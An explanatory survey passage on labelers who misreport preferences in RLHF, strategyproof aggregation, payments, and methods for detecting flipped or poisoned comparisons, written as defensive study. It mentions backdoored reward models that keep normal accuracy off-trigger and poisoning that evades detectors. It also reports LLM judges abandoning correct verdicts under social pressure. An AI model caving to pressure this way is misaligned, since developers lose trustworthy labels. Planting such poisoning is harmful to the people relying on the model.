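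## What happens when labelers misreport to get the policy they want?

A strategic labeler lies only if the lie leads to a policy they like better than the one honesty would produce. An attacker's target could be anything, so a developer has to find the attacker's labels or outvote them. With strategic labelers, the developer can also use a strategyproof method, which combines the labels so that nobody gains by lying.

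### Pooling comparisons amounts to a Borda count

Developers usually pool everyone's comparisons and fit one reward to all of them. But labels can depend on information the reward model isn't given, such as who the labeler was. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call this hidden context, and they prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when it is present, the fitted reward ranks responses by Borda count, which is the chance that a randomly chosen labeler prefers a response to a randomly chosen alternative. In elections, the same rule gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower.

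The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally many comparisons of every pair, and a reward that can take any value for each response. Setting the slope of the loss to zero gives, for every response $a$,

$$\sum_b P(a \succ b) = \sum_b \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big),$$

so each response's predicted wins must equal its actual wins. If $r(a)$ exceeds $r(a')$, every term on the right is larger for $a$ than for $a'$, and $a$ must therefore have more actual wins. (Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large rewards, which leaves the ranking unchanged.)

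Borda count reflects how many people prefer a response but not how strongly they prefer it. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college-admissions chatbot learns to say less about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, because most of its users are better off and would rather read something else. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit from hearing about the grant and 20% gain 10. Mentioning it helps by 1.2 units on average, yet it loses 80% of its comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are.

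Labelers' instructions can also be hidden context. In HH-RLHF, some labels record which response was more helpful and others which was more harmless. On prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers, a reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels preferred the harmful answer 4% of the time, compared with 25% for one trained on both kinds. Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained a model that gives each response a distribution of scores, which is wide where labels conflict. Judging responses by the low end of that distribution reduced the 25% to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. This method helps a developer find disagreement, but it can't distinguish lies from other disagreement.

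### When lying pays

Voting theorists have long known that voters can gain by lying under Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that pooled preference learning has the same problem. Suppose five labelers each compare every pair among responses A, B and C. Three rank them A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. If everyone is honest, A wins 8 comparisons and B wins 7. If the two who prefer B instead report B, C, A, then B still wins 7 but A wins only 6.

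The table shows the policies that result if the reference policy gives each response a third of the time. In the last row, the other three labelers also lie and report A, C, B.

| Reports | Wins for A, B, C | Policy at β = 1 | Policy at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 8, 7, 0 | 60%, 40%, 0% | 98%, 2%, 0% |
| Two lie | 6, 7, 2 | 38%, 51%, 11% | 5%, 95%, 0% |
| All five lie | 6, 4, 5 | 43%, 25%, 33% | 93%, 0.4%, 6% |

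The two labelers lied only about A and C, but this reversed the fitted ranking of A and B, which they had compared truthfully. A still beats each of the others 3–2, which makes it a Condorcet winner, an option that wins every head-to-head contest. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that Borda count can fail to choose such an option. When all five labelers lie, C comes within one win of first place, even though all five like it least.

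Stronger optimisation makes lying more attractive. At $\beta = 0.1$, the two liars get their favourite response 95% of the time instead of 2%. At $\beta = 1$, they get it 51% of the time instead of 40%, but they also get C 11% of the time. Lying then benefits them only if the value they place on A is below about the midpoint of their values for B and C.

This helps explain a result that seems to contradict the Borda argument. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove that pooled RLHF becomes strategyproof as labelers become perfectly consistent, always picking the response they prefer. In their setting, the trained model chooses between two responses at a time, from the same mix of pairs as in training, and picks each with its Bradley-Terry probability. Suppose the model in the example faces each of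 the three pairs once. It then gives B 1.4 times on average whether or not the two labelers lie. The lie only replaces 0.4 answers of A with 0.4 answers of C, which the liars like less. The guarantee fails once training makes the model favor the more popular responses more strongly than the labels do, as a small $\beta$ does.

### One liar among many

Recording who gave each label does not remove the incentive to misreport. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that fit a linear reward for each labeler and then combine the rewards to maximise social welfare, the average of the labelers' true rewards. It shows that labelers can gain by lying under existing methods, including one that maximises the total reward and one that protects the worst-off labeler.

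Suppose response A has 0.5 units of wit and 0.5 of detail, while response B has 0.75 units of wit and no detail. The first labeler values only wit, and the second values only detail. The total reward is 1 for A and 0.75 for B, so the developer trains the model to give A. If the first labeler pretends to dislike detail as much as they like wit, their reported reward for A drops to zero. The reported totals become 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, so the developer trains the model to give B instead. The first labeler's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to zero.

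A single liar can do much more damage than this. Suppose all labelers but one care only about accuracy, and the last cares only about wit. One response is extremely accurate. The other is very slightly witty and otherwise consists of rhyme, which nobody values. The last labeler reports a weight on rhyme as large as all the others' weights on accuracy combined. A method that maximises the total reported reward then picks the rhyming response. The liar gets a very slightly wittier response, while social welfare falls from nearly its maximum to nearly zero.

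This works because fitting each labeler separately lets them report a very strong preference, up to any limit the method sets. In pooled data, a labeler's share of the labels limits their influence, although the five-labeler example shows that even a small share can decide a close result.

### The price of a strategyproof method

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method loses at least $(k-1)/k$ of the best achievable welfare on its worst-case set of $k$ labelers. With five labelers, that is at least 80%.

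The proof turns a training method into a voting rule and applies the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s. According to that theorem, a strategyproof rule that picks a single winner is a dictatorship if at least three candidates can win, meaning the same voter's favourite always wins. Kleine Buening and colleagues turn each candidate into a response with its own feature, so that a linear reward can express any ranking. Each voter becomes a labeler with a reward of 1 for their first choice, just under 1 for their second, and almost 0 for the rest. If the training method is strategyproof, so is the voting rule it produces.

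The theorem then leaves two possibilities, both bad. If only two responses can ever win, the method does badly when all labelers agree that two other responses are best. If the method is a dictatorship, the dictator's first choice may be everyone else's last, while the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favourite. The first choice then gives an average reward of about $1/k$, when the second would have given nearly 1. With a related theorem by Gibbard, the bound extends to methods that choose at random.

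"Worst case" covers every possible combination of labelers' preferences and available responses, so each strategyproof method loses this much on at least one combination. The theorem does not show that such combinations are common, and when all the labelers agree, even a dictatorship loses nothing.

Wojtowicz and colleagues studied how much welfare a strategyproof rule loses under people's real preferences. Their main example, a random dictatorship, answers each query as a randomly chosen labeler would. Nobody can gain by lying, because a labeler's report does not change how often the rule picks them. The rule can lose almost all the achievable welfare when a few people care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose. But when the researchers fitted linear preferences to real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses, the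 rule lost only a limited share of the best achievable welfare in all four cases. Some of the 2,387 people who had compared language-model responses would still have done better with a random choice between the two responses.

### Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that makes lying nearly pointless under further assumptions. MLE stands for maximum-likelihood estimate. With $k$ labelers, $n$ comparisons from each, and $d$ features, the method works as follows:

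1. Fit a separate set of reward weights $\hat\theta_i$ to each labeler's comparisons.
2. Around each estimate, build a confidence set $C_i$ that contains the labeler's reported weights with high probability. It consists of all $\theta$ with $\|\theta - \hat\theta_i\|_{\Sigma_i} \le f$, where $f$ is of order $\sqrt{(d+\log(k/\delta))/n}$ and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. The matrix $\Sigma_i$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over the labeler's comparisons, with $x$ the difference in features. This makes the set narrow for features that the comparisons cover well and wide for the others.
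3. Take one set of weights from each $C_i$ and find the median weight for each feature. Repeating this for every possible selection gives a set $M$ of candidate medians.
4. Choose the policy that does best under its least favourable candidate,

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\theta \in M} \theta\cdot z_\pi,$$

where $z_\pi$ is the average features of the policy's responses.

Using the median limits how much a labeler can change the result by exaggerating. Suppose five labelers give a feature weights of −1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The average is 0.24 and the median is 0.5. If the first labeler reports −10 instead of −1, the average falls to −1.56, but the median stays at 0.5.

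#### The two guarantees

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the amount a labeler can gain by lying is at most

$$c\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \kappa_i = \max_\pi \|z_\pi\|_{\Sigma_i^{-1}},$$

where $c$ is a constant. The possible gain shrinks as each labeler supplies more comparisons. The coefficient $\kappa_i$ is large if some possible policy depends on features that the labeler's comparisons barely cover. It ranges over all policies because a lie could steer training toward any of them.

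The other guarantee limits the loss of welfare compared with the best policy $\pi^*$:

$$c\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} + c\,k\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}\;\max_i\|z_{\pi^*}\|_{\Sigma_i^{-1}}.$$

The left part is the loss from using the median instead of the average, and it shrinks as the number of labelers grows. The right part is estimation error, and for this part the data have to cover only the best policy. Because of the factor $k$, keeping this error constant when the number of labelers doubles requires about four times as many comparisons from each labeler. The bound also holds if labelers exaggerate in whatever way is safest for them, since exaggerating a weight without changing its sign does no harm.

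#### How it escapes the impossibility

The method avoids the impossibility result by assuming that the achievable values of $z_\pi$ form a box, so that a policy can set each feature high or low without affecting the others. The best policy then depends only on the sign of each weight, and taking the median amounts to a majority vote between high and low on each feature, which gives nobody a reason to lie. The assumption doesn't hold in the impossibility proof, where each response has its own feature, so making one response more likely makes others less likely.

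The features of real responses can rarely be set independently. An answer cannot be both very short and very thorough, and when features conflict, labelers can again gain by lying about one to get more of another. The method also has no KL penalty. If it did, the size of the median would matter as well as its sign, and the labeler with a weight of 0.2 could report 10, raise the median from 0.5 to 0.6, and get more of a feature they like.

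Another condition is that the median approaches the average as the number of labelers grows. The proof treats labelers' preferences as independent draws from a thin-tailed distribution, but this is enough to meet the condition only if the distribution is also roughly symmetric. In the Pell Grant example, the average weight on mentioning the grant is 1.2 and the median is −1, so adding labelers and comparisons would only make the method more likely to leave the grant out.

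### Payments

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem does not cover methods that involve payments. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, consider several groups, such as hospitals in one city, sharing a fine-tuned model. Each group reports its size and a reward model, and the provider maximises the groups' total reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. They prove that, without payments, a group can usually gain by lying, for instance by understating how much it likes its least favourite response.

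Their solution adapts the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule from auction theory, which charges each group for the harm its report does to the others. Let $W_{-i}(\pi)$ be the other groups' total reward minus the penalty, $\pi$ the policy trained on all the reports, and $\pi_{-i}$ the policy trained without group $i$. Group $i$ pays

$$p_i = W_{-i}(\pi_{-i}) - W_{-i}(\pi).$$

If $v_i(\pi)$ is the group's own reward, its net payoff is $v_i(\pi) + W_{-i}(\pi) - W_{-i}(\pi_{-i})$. The last term does not depend on what the group reports. The sum of the first two is what the provider maximises when the group reports truthfully, so the group cannot gain by misreporting.

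In the wit and detail example, the first labeler pays nothing if they are honest, because the developer would choose A even without them. If they lie, the model gives B and they pay 0.5, the amount the other labeler loses. That leaves them with 0.25, compared with 0.5 if they are honest.

Calculating the payments for $n$ groups requires $n$ extra training runs. To save computation, Sun and colleagues suggest stopping these runs early, which keeps honesty optimal but can make some payments negative. The provider could also reuse models saved during the main run, which requires no extra training but weakens the guarantee. The scheme is better suited to customers who jointly buy a model than to annotators, who expect the developer to pay them.

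Peer prediction pays the labelers instead. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), such schemes can elicit honest opinions when nobody can check the answer right away. One kind pays labelers for agreeing with one another, which would also reward shared biases. A labeler who cares more about the policy than the fee could still lie.

### Weighting labelers by past accuracy

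Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, encourage honest reporting by tying each labeler's influence to their accuracy. In each round, labelers report the probability that one response is better, and the developer takes an average of the reports, weighted by labeler. The developer later learns the right answer, 1 or 0, and multiplies each labeler's weight by 1 minus $\alpha$ times their squared error, where $\alpha$ is a small step size.

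A labeler who believes the probability is $q$ but reports $s$ expects a squared error of

$$q(1-s)^2 + (1-q)s^2 = (s-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is smallest when $s = q$. A labeler who is 70% sure expects an error of 0.21 from an honest report and 0.30 from claiming certainty. Hedge, a standard rule that shrinks weights exponentially with the error, lacks this property and rewards some overstatement.

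With $N$ labelers and $T$ rounds, the total squared error exceeds that of the best single labeler by at most $3\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$. For 5 labelers and 500 rounds, this bound is about 0.12 per round. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, add that if the later check is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, a labeler's best report differs from the truth by at most $\varepsilon$.

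This approach works only if the right answer eventually becomes known. The 2026 paper uses traffic reports, which road sensors can confirm, but no sensor can confirm that a blunt answer is better than a polite one. Gradually handing control to one labeler also makes little sense when labelers differ in taste. Finally, the proof assumes that labelers want weight for its own sake. Someone who wants a particular policy could report honestly to gain weight, then lie once when it matters.

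### Tests on language models

Payments have been tested most directly. Sun and colleagues used Llama-2 7B and two pairs of groups, with reward models standing in for the groups. In one pair, one group favoured harmlessness and the other humour. In the second pair, one group favoured faithful summaries and the other summaries of high overall quality. The first group in each pair misreported either by overstating its size or by subtracting some of the other group's reward from its own. Both kinds of misreporting raised its reward when there were no payments, but with payments, it was best off reporting honestly in every setting.

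To save computation, Sun and colleagues blended specialised models in different proportions and had the provider pick the best blend. When the list of blends is fixed, the argument for the payment rule already shows that honesty is optimal. The experiment is therefore better evidence that, without payments, simple lies benefit the people who tell them than that the payments would work with real customers.

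The tests of accuracy weighting are further from ordinary preference training. The 2024 paper used a summarisation task with randomly generated preferences and right answers, and reported the labelers' weights and errors but not the quality of the summaries. In the 2026 paper, Hao and Duan fine-tuned GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, to classify radio channels as busy or idle, using radio receivers of varying quality as the labelers. Hao and Duan report significantly better performance than with other ways of combining the receivers' reports. The test shows that the weights can pick out accurate sources, but not whether weighting would deter people from misreporting, because radio receivers have no stake in the policy.

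## Can corrupted comparisons be detected?

If developers knew which comparisons were corrupted, they could delete or relabel them before training. Their most common check is an indirect one, in which they train the reward model on some of the labelled comparisons and measure how often it scores the winning response higher in the others. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) describes this accuracy as the main way researchers evaluate reward models.

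The held-out comparisons usually come from the same source as the training data, so they contain the same errors. Suppose 80 of 100 labels in the flu comparison favour A, and someone changes 35 of them to B, leaving a 45–55 split. If the held-out labels have the same split, a corrupted reward model that prefers B scores 55%, while one that prefers A scores only 45%. A backdoor can pass the check even when the test labels are clean. Rando and Tramèr's poisoned reward models stayed about 74% accurate on prompts without the trigger.

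### Accuracy and margins

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested the check under favourable conditions, with corrupted training labels and untouched test labels. Wu randomly flipped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training labels in HH-RLHF, then trained reward models on the results using DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion).

DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were wrong, by 2.5 points at 20%, and by 4.5 points at 30%. It reached chance only at 50%. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which studies reward models trained on graded preferences, reports similar stability. With 25% random corruption, average accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark was 80.4%, down from 84.3% without added noise. Under systematic shifts in the labels, it stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%.

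The reward margin, the average reward gap in favour of the labelled winner, was much more sensitive to wrong labels than accuracy was. Wu estimates that it halved when 16.3% of labels were wrong for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Accuracy doesn't reflect this loss because randomly flipped labels shrink the gaps but usually leave the same response ahead.

Gemma's figure is higher than the theory of random flips allows. With unlimited data and an unrestricted reward function, random flips at rate $\varepsilon$ leave at most $1-2\varepsilon$ of any gap, so the margin should fall by at least half when 25% of labels are wrong. Wu trained each model for only one pass through the data, which may not have been enough to reach the best fit.

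Corrupted comparisons are hard to detect from margins, because a developer doesn't know what the margin would have been with clean labels. If 80% of labelers prefer A and 10% of labels are flipped at random, the expected split is 74–26, the same as with clean labels when 74% of labelers prefer A.

### Tests that need a clean model

Wu found that statistical tests could detect the corruption by comparing the suspect model with one trained on clean labels. McNemar's test uses only the test pairs that exactly one of the two models ranks correctly. With 10% of the labels flipped, the corrupted DeBERTa model ranked about 966 of the 8,552 test pairs (11.3%) differently from the clean model. The 0.9-point fall in accuracy implies that about 522 of these changed from right to wrong and 444 from wrong to right. Most of these changes cancel out in the accuracy figure, but a split this uneven would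 occur only about 1% of the time if the flips had done no harm.

In Wu's experiment, this test detected 10% corruption in 64% of trials and 20% or more every time. Another test, which compared groups of five training runs, detected corruption at every level. Both tests show that two models differ but not which comparisons are bad. A developer who already had enough clean data to train the reference model could use that data instead.

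Wu also flipped 30% of labels selectively, either on the pairs with the largest margins (clear pairs) or on those with the smallest (close pairs). For DeBERTa, flips on close pairs reversed 40% of the clean model's rankings, compared with 23% for flips on clear pairs and 20% for random flips. This matters because honest mistakes probably cluster on close pairs.

This result is surprising, however, because reversing the labels on a pair that people are evenly split over should change little. In a linear model, each flip weakens the learned ranking most when the gap between the two options is large. Wu does not explain the discrepancy, so it is unclear whether close pairs are this sensitive in other datasets.

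### A rising score is not evidence

To see how corrupted reward models affect a policy's answers, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and used each reward model to pick the best of N. The clean reward model's score served as the gold score. Picking the best of 64 with the clean model raised the gold score by 0.335. The gain shrank as corruption increased, and at 50% corruption it was about zero, no better than picking at random.

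Every corrupted model's own score still rose with N, as expected, because the highest of 64 scores is at least as high as the highest of any 32 of them. A developer therefore can't tell from a rising proxy reward whether the answers are improving. Even the model trained with 50% of its comparisons flipped did not score responses at random, since its scores had a rank correlation of 0.39 with response length.

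Wu's claim that accuracy misses this loss of quality is only partly true. The gain disappeared at 50% corruption, but accuracy had also fallen to chance there, which any developer would have noticed. Accuracy is more misleading at 10–30% corruption, where it looks almost normal even though some of the gain is lost. The experiment used small reward models and no reinforcement learning. Its gold standard was another of these models, so the scores measure departure from the clean model's judgements rather than people's.

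Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used larger models and found accuracy more informative. They trained ten versions of an 8-billion-parameter reward model, each with a different share of labels flipped, and used each in turn as the gold standard for the other nine. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. But reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. Accuracy predicted policy quality better when it was measured on more responses per prompt.

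### Asking labelers to check their own labels

Wu tested whether labelers would notice a wrong label if they saw it again. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After four of these comparisons, Wu used the next page to show participants the response they had rejected, describe it as their choice, and ask them to justify it.

Participants reported the swap in only 18 of 200 cases (9%). One had chosen an answer that traced the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer in its place, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiment, which used photographs of faces, people noticed 13% of swaps.

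Some of the 91% who said nothing may have been aware of the swap. In 69 of the 200 cases, the justification described the response the participant had actually chosen, which suggests that they remembered it or hadn't read the new one closely. Another 42 justifications described the response that had been swapped in, and 71 were too vague to attribute to either. The page also showed only one response, whereas annotation software often shows both.

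The study suggests that people asked to confirm a label may not notice that a software fault or an attacker has reversed it. It doesn't show that the original choices were wrong, since the swap came afterwards.

Wu then tried a similar trick on fifteen language models used as judges, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. All fifteen were well behind the best models of late 2026. After each model chose between two responses and explained its choice, Wu calmly told it that it had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time.

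The models could catch the error by rereading their earlier answer. When Wu had them give only a choice, without an explanation, four accepted the false attribution significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still detected nearly every error. Social pressure was far more effective. When the message attributed the choice correctly but argued for the other response, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. A developer who asks a model judge to reconsider its labels may therefore replace good labels with the ones the request seems to favour.

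### Influence functions

Influence functions, which use the inverse Hessian $H^{-1}$ to estimate how one label shifts the fitted weights, can also point to individual comparisons that may be wrong. If comparison $i$, with loss $\ell_i$, counts slightly more in training, the loss $L_{\text{val}}$ on a small set of trusted comparisons changes at the rate

$$I_i = -\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top} H^{-1}\nabla \ell_i.$$

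A positive score means that the comparison makes the model worse on the trusted set. For a linear reward, writing $z$ for the labelled winner's features minus the loser's and $g$ for the fitted gap in the winner's favour, the score becomes

$$I_i = -\sigma(-g_i)\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{val}}\sigma(-g_j)\; z_j^{\top}H^{-1}z_i.$$

A comparison gets a high score when it pushes against the trusted comparisons and its label surprises the model.

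In the earlier example with two features, correctness and length, half of the comparisons paired a correct short answer with a wrong long one, and 40% of the labels in that half had been reversed. Suppose the trusted set contains only pairs of this kind, with the correct short answer winning. Every label for a wrong long answer then gets the same positive score. Of every 100 labels in that half, 32 are reversed labels for the wrong answer and 12 are honest labels for it, and the method can't tell them apart. Labels in the other half, where the correct answer is the long one, score exactly zero, so the method misses errors there. A backdoor that affects only prompts with a trigger would also score near zero unless the trusted set contained the trigger.

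Min and colleagues tested influence functions on the Llama-3-8B reward model whose training labels they had flipped in favour of longer or more sycophantic responses. They used a trusted set of 2,629 comparisons won by helpful, concise responses to find the length flips, and a trusted set of 171 won by helpful, objective responses to find the sycophancy flips.

The study measured detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen flipped comparison gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unflipped one. Guessing gives 0.5. Influence functions reached 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy. The baselines, which used either a comparison's distance from the trusted ones or the reward model's uncertainty, reached about 0.6. At the same false-alarm rate, influence functions caught 5.3 percentage points more of the length flips than GPT-4o and 25.6 points more than Gemini 1.5 Pro. For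 sycophancy, the gaps were 14.8 and 11.9 points, respectively.

Detectors with these AUCs would still raise many false alarms, because most comparisons are unflipped. If the scores of flipped and unflipped comparisons are normally distributed with the same spread, a threshold that flags 10% of the unflipped comparisons would catch about 46% of the length flips and 31% of the sycophancy flips. Only 6.56% of the labels were flipped in the length experiment and 4.17% in the sycophancy experiment, so about three in four flagged comparisons would be unflipped in the first and seven in eight in the second.

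A human survey gave more encouraging results on the original HH-RLHF labels. Among the 100 comparisons ranked most harmful using the concise trusted set, reviewers judged 47 to be mislabelled, 38 correct and 15 tied. In a random sample of 100, they judged 13 to be mislabelled. Reviewing the top-ranked comparisons would therefore find errors more than three times as fast as reviewing a random sample, but deleting them automatically would remove many good comparisons.

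The trusted set can be small, since 50 comparisons were enough for accurate detection. But it must resemble the training data. When Min and colleagues took it from HelpSteer2, a different preference dataset, the AUC dropped to 0.62. It must also illustrate the bias the developer suspects. Preparing 100,000 comparisons took about 11 hours, but computing the scores then took only 92 seconds, so a developer can check for several suspected biases.

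Filtering without a particular bias in mind has helped less. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, used 100 ordinary validation comparisons to score about 8,500 comparisons of short summaries. Removing the worst 10% and retraining a 1-billion-parameter reward model improved accuracy by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant on 1,000 test pairs. When they left out the Hessian and compared gradients directly, the method was about as good as random selection at finding harmful comparisons. The test was hard because they had removed the original posts, so the model saw only the summaries.

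### Looking inside the reward model

*SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder rather than a set of trusted labels. This small network represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a refusal or a discriminatory remark. SAFER's dictionary had 16,384 features, of which at most 64 could be active at once.

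The researchers looked for features whose activity differed most between winning and losing responses in safety data, had GPT-4o rate how relevant each was to safety, and kept 32. They counted features more active in winning responses as safe and the others as unsafe. They then scored each comparison by how much safer the winner looked than the loser, adjusting for length, and treated the lowest-scoring comparisons as candidates for removal.

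Shi, Xie and colleagues applied this to 102,000 comparisons and retrained Llama-3.2 reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench after they removed 4% of the data. The reward-based method chose which comparisons to remove by the gap between the two responses' scores.

| Reward model | All data | Random removal | Reward-based removal | SAFER |
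|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 92.3% | 93.0% | 92.8% | 94.2% |
| 3 billion parameters | 94.9% | 94.3% | 94.5% | 96.5% |

Removing 4% of the data worked best and barely reduced accuracy on ordinary chat. Safety accuracy was less than two percentage points higher than with the full dataset, a difference of about 14 of the benchmark's 740 safety pairs. The experiment also included no planted errors, so it doesn't show what share of wrong labels SAFER would catch.

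SAFER depends on the suspect data in another way, because it uses the labels to decide whether a feature counts as safe or unsafe. If most comparisons involving a feature were wrong, the method would treat a safe feature as unsafe, or the reverse, and remove the correct comparisons. It can find scattered errors that contradict the rest of the dataset, but not consistent errors. It also misses errors unrelated to the chosen features, such as a preference for one brand.

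### The UltraFeedback error

Someone found a real labelling error by reading the data. OpenBMB (2023), an open-source AI group, released the UltraFeedback dataset, in which GPT-4 rated several models' responses to about 64,000 prompts on four qualities. Argilla's *Introducing Notus* explains that GPT-4 also wrote a critique of each response with an overall score. The developers of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, used that score to decide which response won.

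Argilla, a company that makes tools for labelling data, sorted the winning responses by score and read some of the highest-scoring ones. According to its *Model Card for Notus 7B v1*, many had very negative critiques but a score of 10, the maximum. Argilla found hundreds of such cases, reported the bug, and later narrowed the problem to about 2,000 examples.

Wu describes this as a scoring bug whose correction changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. According to Argilla, however, while the overall scores still needed repair, the company picked winners by the average of the four ratings instead. Switching to that rule caused the change of about 50%, so most of it probably reflects differences between two reasonable measures, and the bug itself may have affected far fewer comparisons.

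Argilla then trained its own model, Notus, in the same way as Zephyr except for the preference data, and released it on 1 December 2023. Notus scored 7.30 on MT-Bench against Zephyr's 7.34, and its win rate on another chat benchmark, AlpacaEval, was 91.4% against 90.6%. The results barely differed even though the winner had changed in half of the comparisons, so ordinary benchmarks would probably not have exposed the bug. The written critiques exposed it because they also recorded GPT-4's opinion, and they contradicted the score.

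### Comparing labelers with one another

When several people label the same item, a developer can look for labelers who disagree with everyone else. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) did this outside preference learning, with eight workers labeling each Reddit post by its stance on Brexit. Agreement in two batches of 1,000 posts was unexpectedly low, at 0.75 and 0.71. The researchers removed workers who matched the majority of the other seven less than 25% of the time and collected new labels. Agreement then rose to 0.87 and 0.91.

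Checking how often each labeler agrees with the majority catches people who click without reading, but not a labeler who lies only on a particular topic. Suppose a labeler normally agrees with the majority 75% of the time, but only 25% of the time on the 5% of comparisons that mention a certain brand. Their overall rate drops to 72.5%. Over 200 comparisons, chance alone moves an honest labeler's rate by about three points, so a drop of 2.5 points doesn't stand out.

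Repeated labels can also put an upper bound on the rate of random flips. If 98% of labelers agree on an obvious comparison, the random flip rate there can't exceed 2%. Errors on difficult comparisons could still be much more common.

Removing inconsistent labelers can change whose preferences count. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the more consistent half of the labelers rated content 13 points more harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the less consistent half did. Removing the inconsistent labelers changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The paper warns against treating inconsistent labelers as simply bad labelers.

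### What each check needs

| Check | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Test labels without the error | Biases shared by the test labels, moderate random flips, backdoors |
| Comparing trained models | A model trained on clean labels, ideally several | Which comparisons are wrong |
| Influence functions | A small trusted set that shows the suspected bias | Errors of kinds missing from that set |
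| SAFER | Mostly correct labels and a chosen topic, such as safety | Consistent errors and other topics |
| Agreement between labelers | Several labels per comparison, with labeler identities | Shared biases, rare or coordinated lies |
| Reading written reasons | A reason for each label | Labels with equally mistaken reasons |

Detectors that look for unusual data work poorly when an attacker makes poisoned comparisons look ordinary. In a test on image generation, *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) found that detectors based on reward scores caught at most 8.6% of poisoned comparisons at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Developers therefore also need training methods that tolerate undetected errors.

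Public datasets often lack the information these checks require. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) notes that many don't record who gave each label. For HelpSteer2, it had to treat each position in the list of labels as one labeler, which may combine several people. The makers of HH-RLHF knew who their workers were, but according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), they banned only a few who gave very poor data and didn't otherwise filter by agreement.

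Clean labels are also scarce, and researchers disagree about how many labels in existing datasets are wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of HH-RLHF is noisy, three times the share that reviewers called mislabelled in Min and colleagues' random sample. Wu puts the figure at 10–15%. Even on that lower estimate, the "clean" reward model Wu used as a gold standard was trained on at least 16,000 wrong labels.

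## Can the training loss correct for random label errors?

Developers who can't find the wrong labels may still know roughly how common they are. If the errors are random flips at a known rate $\varepsilon$ below one half, changing the loss can undo their average effect.

Write $g$ for the fitted reward gap in favour of the labelled winner, whether it comes from a reward model or from the policy in DPO. The ordinary loss on a comparison is $\ell(g) = -\log\sigma(g)$, and with the label reversed it would be $\ell(-g)$. Conservative DPO, which Chowdhury and colleagues credit to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, blends the two:

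$$L_{\text{cons}}(g) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(g) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-g).$$

Chowdhury and colleagues' own loss, robust DPO, subtracts the reversed loss and rescales:

$$L_{\text{rob}}(g) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(g) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-g)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Since $\ell(-g) = \ell(g) + g$, these simplify to $\ell(g) + \varepsilon g$ and $\ell(g) - \varepsilon g/(1-2\varepsilon)$. Conservative DPO therefore penalises large gaps, while robust DPO rewards them. Random flips shrink gaps, and only robust DPO counteracts this.

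To see that it undoes the damage exactly, let $g$ be the gap in favour of the response that the labeler meant to choose. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the recorded label is right and the loss is $L_{\text{rob}}(g)$. With probability $\varepsilon$ it is reversed and the loss is $L_{\text{rob}}(-g)$. The average is

$$\frac{\big[(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2\big]\,\ell(g) + \big[\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon) - \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\big]\,\ell(-g)}{1-2\varepsilon} = \ell(g),$$

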